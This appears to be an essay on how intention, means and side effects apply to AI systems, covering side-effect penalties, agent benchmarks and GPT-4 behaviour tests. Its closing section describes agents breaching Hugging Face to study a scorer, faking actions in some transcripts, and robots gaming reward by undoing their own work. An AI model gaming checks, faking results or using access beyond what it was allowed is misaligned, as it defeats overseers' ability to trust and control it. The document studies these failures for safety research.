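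In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but not when the question mentioned an apple. When GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana". These are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way.

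In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behavior, so the definition seems to imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognized this, but the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

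Their test can't distinguish these explanations, because the added sentence fixed one outcome but also told GPT-4 something about the text and the user. In a causal model, we can set one variable without otherwise changing the model, but changing a prompt also changes the evidence the system uses to work out its situation. A tester could try several sentences that convey the same knowledge without naming the explosive, and see whether GPT-4 still refuses.

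Researchers continue to use this kind of test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition by Ward and others on which an agent intended an outcome if another policy would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed. It then assesses intent at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was structured as it was in order to cause it. This is easier to investigate, since designers leave documents and can answer questions. But the coffee robot's designers may never have thought about whether it would let people switch it off, and in that case an inquiry into their reasons would not reveal that the robot intends to stop people from doing so.

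## Separating an AI's goal from its collateral effects

Definitions of intention can help us judge what a machine has already done. A designer might also want to use the distinction between means and side effects in advance, to build a machine that does its task and otherwise leaves things alone.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves any time. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and it may not be feasible to list them all. The paper therefore considers a *side-effect penalty*, which lowers the robot's score for any "change to the environment", but this would also penalize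 the robot for moving the box.

### Penalizing every change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give such a system the objective

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the system's score for its task, *R* measures how much the world differs from one where nobody switched the system on, and *μ* is the weight of the penalty. They point out that we want only the *negative* impact to be low, but we can't define the negative impacts ahead of time.

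A small calculation shows why the weight alone may not solve this. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, working carefully costs 1, and working carelessly breaks a vase. The task itself requires *T* changes, each as large as breaking the vase, and every change costs *μ*. The robot has three options:

- Do nothing: 0
- Work carefully: 10 − 1 − *μT*
- Work carelessly: 10 − *μ*(*T* + 1)

Careful work scores higher than careless work only if the weight *μ* is more than 1, and higher than doing nothing only if *μ* is less than 9/*T*. If the robot only has to fetch a key, *T* might be 1, and any weight between 1 and 9 makes it work carefully. But if it has to clear out a flooded room and *T* is 12, the weight would have to be more than 1 and less than 0.75, which is impossible. The robot works carelessly with a low weight and does nothing with a higher one. If the penalty ignores the 12 changes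 that make up the task, any weight above 1 makes the robot work carefully.

Armstrong and Levinstein have a similar worry about starting with a very large weight *μ* and lowering it until the system does something useful. The system might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may also be no safe weight, because even the news that a powerful AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI.

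Penalizing only irreversible changes doesn't remove the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state is the same whether the robot breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire, so once it has broken the first egg, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid starting a fire.

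A penalty for side effects can lead a robot to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a simulated robot that earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Under some penalties, the rescued vase counted as a change from what would have happened anyway, so robots trained with them collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

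In more recent work, penalizing side effects still involves a tradeoff with task performance. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do each other favors that can harm an absent team. A penalty for harmful favors reduced the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also did favors less often, with the rate falling from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The tradeoff may be worthwhile, but some of the extra safety came from helping less. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had found a similar tradeoff in a video game, where training with a penalty almost always made agents worse at their tasks.

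Most of these penalties compare the agent's action with a baseline, often that of doing nothing, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this as the typical approach. One well-known version, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue various other goals. It counts gains in ability as well as losses, so a robot that picks up a key is penalized for becoming able to open doors. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt it to language-model agents by using scores from several overseers, and they raise the penalty's weight after each failure. Adjusting the weight helps if a good weight exists, but none does in the case of the flooded room. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks a term for impact above the task reward, so the agent pursues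 the task only as far as the higher-ranked values allow.

### A key and a vase

It may seem that the penalty should simply ignore whatever the agent intends and cover only its side effects. To see what this would do, suppose a robot earns 10 for bringing its owner a key, and a broken vase costs it 12. The penalty ignores every other change. We can vary how the vase is related to the key:

- *The vase in the path.* The robot can knock the vase over on its way to the key, or take a detour that costs 1.
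- *The shard.* The key has fallen behind a grating. The robot can smash the vase and reach the key with a long shard, or fetch a hook from the next room, which costs 1.
- *The sealed key.* The key is inside the vase, and the robot can get it out only by breaking the vase.

| Version | What breaking the vase is | If the penalty covers every broken vase | If the penalty exempts intended effects |
|---|---|---|---|
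| The vase in the path | A foreseen side effect | Takes the detour (9) | Takes the detour (9) |
| The shard | An intended means | Fetches the hook (9) | Smashes the vase (10) |
| The sealed key | Depends on the description | Leaves the key (0) | Smashes the vase (10) if breaking it counts as intended, otherwise leaves the key (0) |

The exemption makes no difference to the vase in the path. In the shard version, it makes the robot worse, because the robot destroys something its owner values to save a trip to the next room. The exemption could help with the sealed key, but only if we can say whether the robot intends to break the vase.

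This is the closeness problem again. The robot needs an opening big enough for the key, and only until the key is out. Following Bennett, we could say that it intends the opening and merely foresees that the vase will be ruined. Following FitzPatrick, we could say that it gets the key by smashing the vase, and that being in pieces constitutes being ruined. The formal definitions don't determine which answer is right, because they give a result only after someone has chosen the variables. A designer can settle this by writing the goal as "break open the vase and bring me the key" instead of "bring me the key", but the designer has then decided what to exempt before the robot has any intentions.

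*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) offers a simpler test. An effect is a side effect if the agent could still achieve its goal without the things involved in that effect, and a means otherwise. Breaking the vase in the path is a side effect because the robot could still get the key if the vase weren't there. Without the vase that supplies the shard, the robot would have nothing to reach with, so breaking that vase is a means. But if we remove the vase around the sealed key and leave the key in place, the robot can just pick the key up. By this test, smashing the vase is therefore a side effect, even though the robot has to aim at it and hit it hard enough. The same problem arises with Foot's cave explorers, who could get out easily if the stuck man weren't there. The test works for things an agent uses, but not for obstacles. If removing the vase also removes the key, smashing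 the vase becomes a means, so we again have to decide how to describe the situation.

Even a perfect theory of closeness wouldn't settle whether the robot should smash the vase to get the key sealed inside. The robot's plan is the same whether the vase is a clay money box or an heirloom, but the owner probably expects it to smash a money box and would probably rather call a locksmith than have it smash an heirloom.

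### Where the line can come from

A robot that maximizes *U* compares whole futures, as Strategic Bomber does on the holistic account of his decision. The total *U* of a future in which the robot smashes the vase doesn't show which part of that future it intends. We therefore need something besides its ranking of futures to separate the task from its collateral effects, such as the structure of the robot's plan or a boundary that its designer sets.

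If the robot has an explicit plan, we can look for the steps it takes in order to get the key. A robot that has only learned which actions earn reward may have no such plan. We could try to infer its intentions from its utilities, but if the penalty depends on what it intends, those utilities also depend on its intentions. In the shard version, smashing the vase carries no penalty because the robot intends it, and the lack of a penalty is why the robot intends it.

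Krakovna and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty. They define *interference* as departing from a default course of action for some purpose other than the current task. In their example, a robot takes food away from a person who is eating it, because the robot gets extra reward for keeping future tasks possible and some of those tasks might involve the food. To make the definition precise, they set the reward for the current task to zero and check whether the extra reward would still give the robot a reason to depart from the default. This test identifies actions the designer has encouraged by accident, but it doesn't determine which effects of the task itself a penalty should ignore.

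Armstrong and Levinstein let designers decide what to exempt. If a system's only useful output is a message, its designer can leave the message's content out of the penalty *R*. The penalty still covers every other way the system could affect the world, but nothing limits the harm the message could do. They also suggest a way to get a large effect without exempting it. Suppose we need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each is designed to consider only what happens if the other is switched off. One coordinate is useless without the other, so each AI counts its own impact as low, but together they deflect the asteroid. This works only if the designers know exactly which large effect they want and neither AI can detect that the other is running.

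*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. Any other change counts as *collateral damage*, apart from some routine bookkeeping. For example, an agent answering a customer's email may also add an unauthorized comment to a linked internal ticket. If it does this to get information for its reply, the comment is an intended means but still counts as collateral damage.

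Eleven models from early 2026 caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the goal. Much of this damage came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. In these cases, the benchmark's rules don't let the agent change anything until it has asked what the user means. When ambiguous requests are excluded, the rate for successful runs falls to 4.1%. The study describes its boundaries as defaults that others can inspect, not as universally correct. This is sensible, because a different employer might welcome the comment on the ticket.

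### How exempting means reverses double effect

The doctrine of double effect is stricter about harmful means than about harmful side effects, whereas a penalty that exempts intended effects is stricter about side effects. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis, 2024) describes software that applies the doctrine's conditions to a machine's choices. If we count the key as worth more than the vase, a robot running this software may knock over a vase in its path but may not smash one to get a shard, because the damage would then be a means. A robot with the exemption may smash the vase for the shard but is penalized for knocking over the one in its path.

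The exemption also gives a robot an incentive to use the damage it does. In the first version, it could knock over the vase in its path and then use a shard to pull the key slightly closer. The shard hardly helps, but the exemption applies because the robot now breaks the vase as a means, and the robot avoids most of the extra effort of the detour. Using the damage doesn't excuse it, just as a person who ran over a neighbor's fence would have no better excuse if they then burned the wood for heat.

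The reversal arises because designers use the distinction to decide which changes belong to the job, while defenders of double effect use it to decide which harms are hardest to justify. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the designer's aim as getting a system to achieve something and "do nothing else". That doesn't imply that the system may do whatever it finds useful along the way. The Alignment Forum's page *low impact* discusses telling an AI to affect as few things as possible "above the minimum necessary". This suggests exempting from penalty only the changes the task requires. The robot would then be penalized for smashing a vase when it could have fetched a hook, but not for breaking the vase in which the key is sealed.

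This is an improvement, but a task may still require unacceptable harm. If the only way to get the key is to break into the house next door, the owner presumably wants the robot to give up. A limit on necessary harm therefore has to depend on how bad the harm is and who has agreed to it, not just on its place in the plan.

### Whether a designer should ask about intention at all

This may suggest that intention is the wrong test for a machine, and that we should penalize expected harm whatever its role in the plan. The owner has lost a vase whether the robot used it or bumped into it, and a robot that could foresee the damage could have taken it into account. Amodei and colleagues give this position some support. They treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

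Some recent tests fit this approach. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it *harmful success* when a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does unintended damage, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.

This seems right as an account of what to penalize. It avoids both the package-deal and closeness problems, since nobody has to decide which effects the robot intends. However, it requires knowing what people value, and designers turned to general penalties because they couldn't write all of that down. A penalty on change substitutes for this knowledge, but it still needs some way to allow the changes people want.

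Knowing what a machine intends also helps predict what it will do next. If a robot knocks over a vase because it is in the way, moving the vase solves the problem. If the robot breaks the vase to get a shard, it may look for the vase after it is moved, or for a window to break. Giving the robot a hook to use instead of a shard would work better. Bratman's marks of intention are useful for such predictions even if intended damage is no worse than foreseen damage.

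### What the Hugging Face breach was for

Investigators had to ask such a question after AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in which they had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

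On this account, the breach was a means, so a penalty that exempted intended means would not have discouraged it. Exempting whatever a task requires might not have helped either, because an agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating. Hiding the answers better would also have done little to stop agents that already had them.

The evidence for such a motive is limited. The same behavior can fit several purposes, and the agents' interest in the scorer makes sense only once we know about their false belief. Different agents may also have had different reasons for the same act, and METR reports that many joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Agents' written reasoning can reveal beliefs and purposes that their actions don't, but the reason an agent writes down may not be the one that produced the action. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained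 actions or outputs that the agents had faked, though the cases it found were small tests. Because there was far too much material for people to read, METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

Ward and colleagues' behavioral test suggests also checking whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had already had a full description of the scorer. METR couldn't try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
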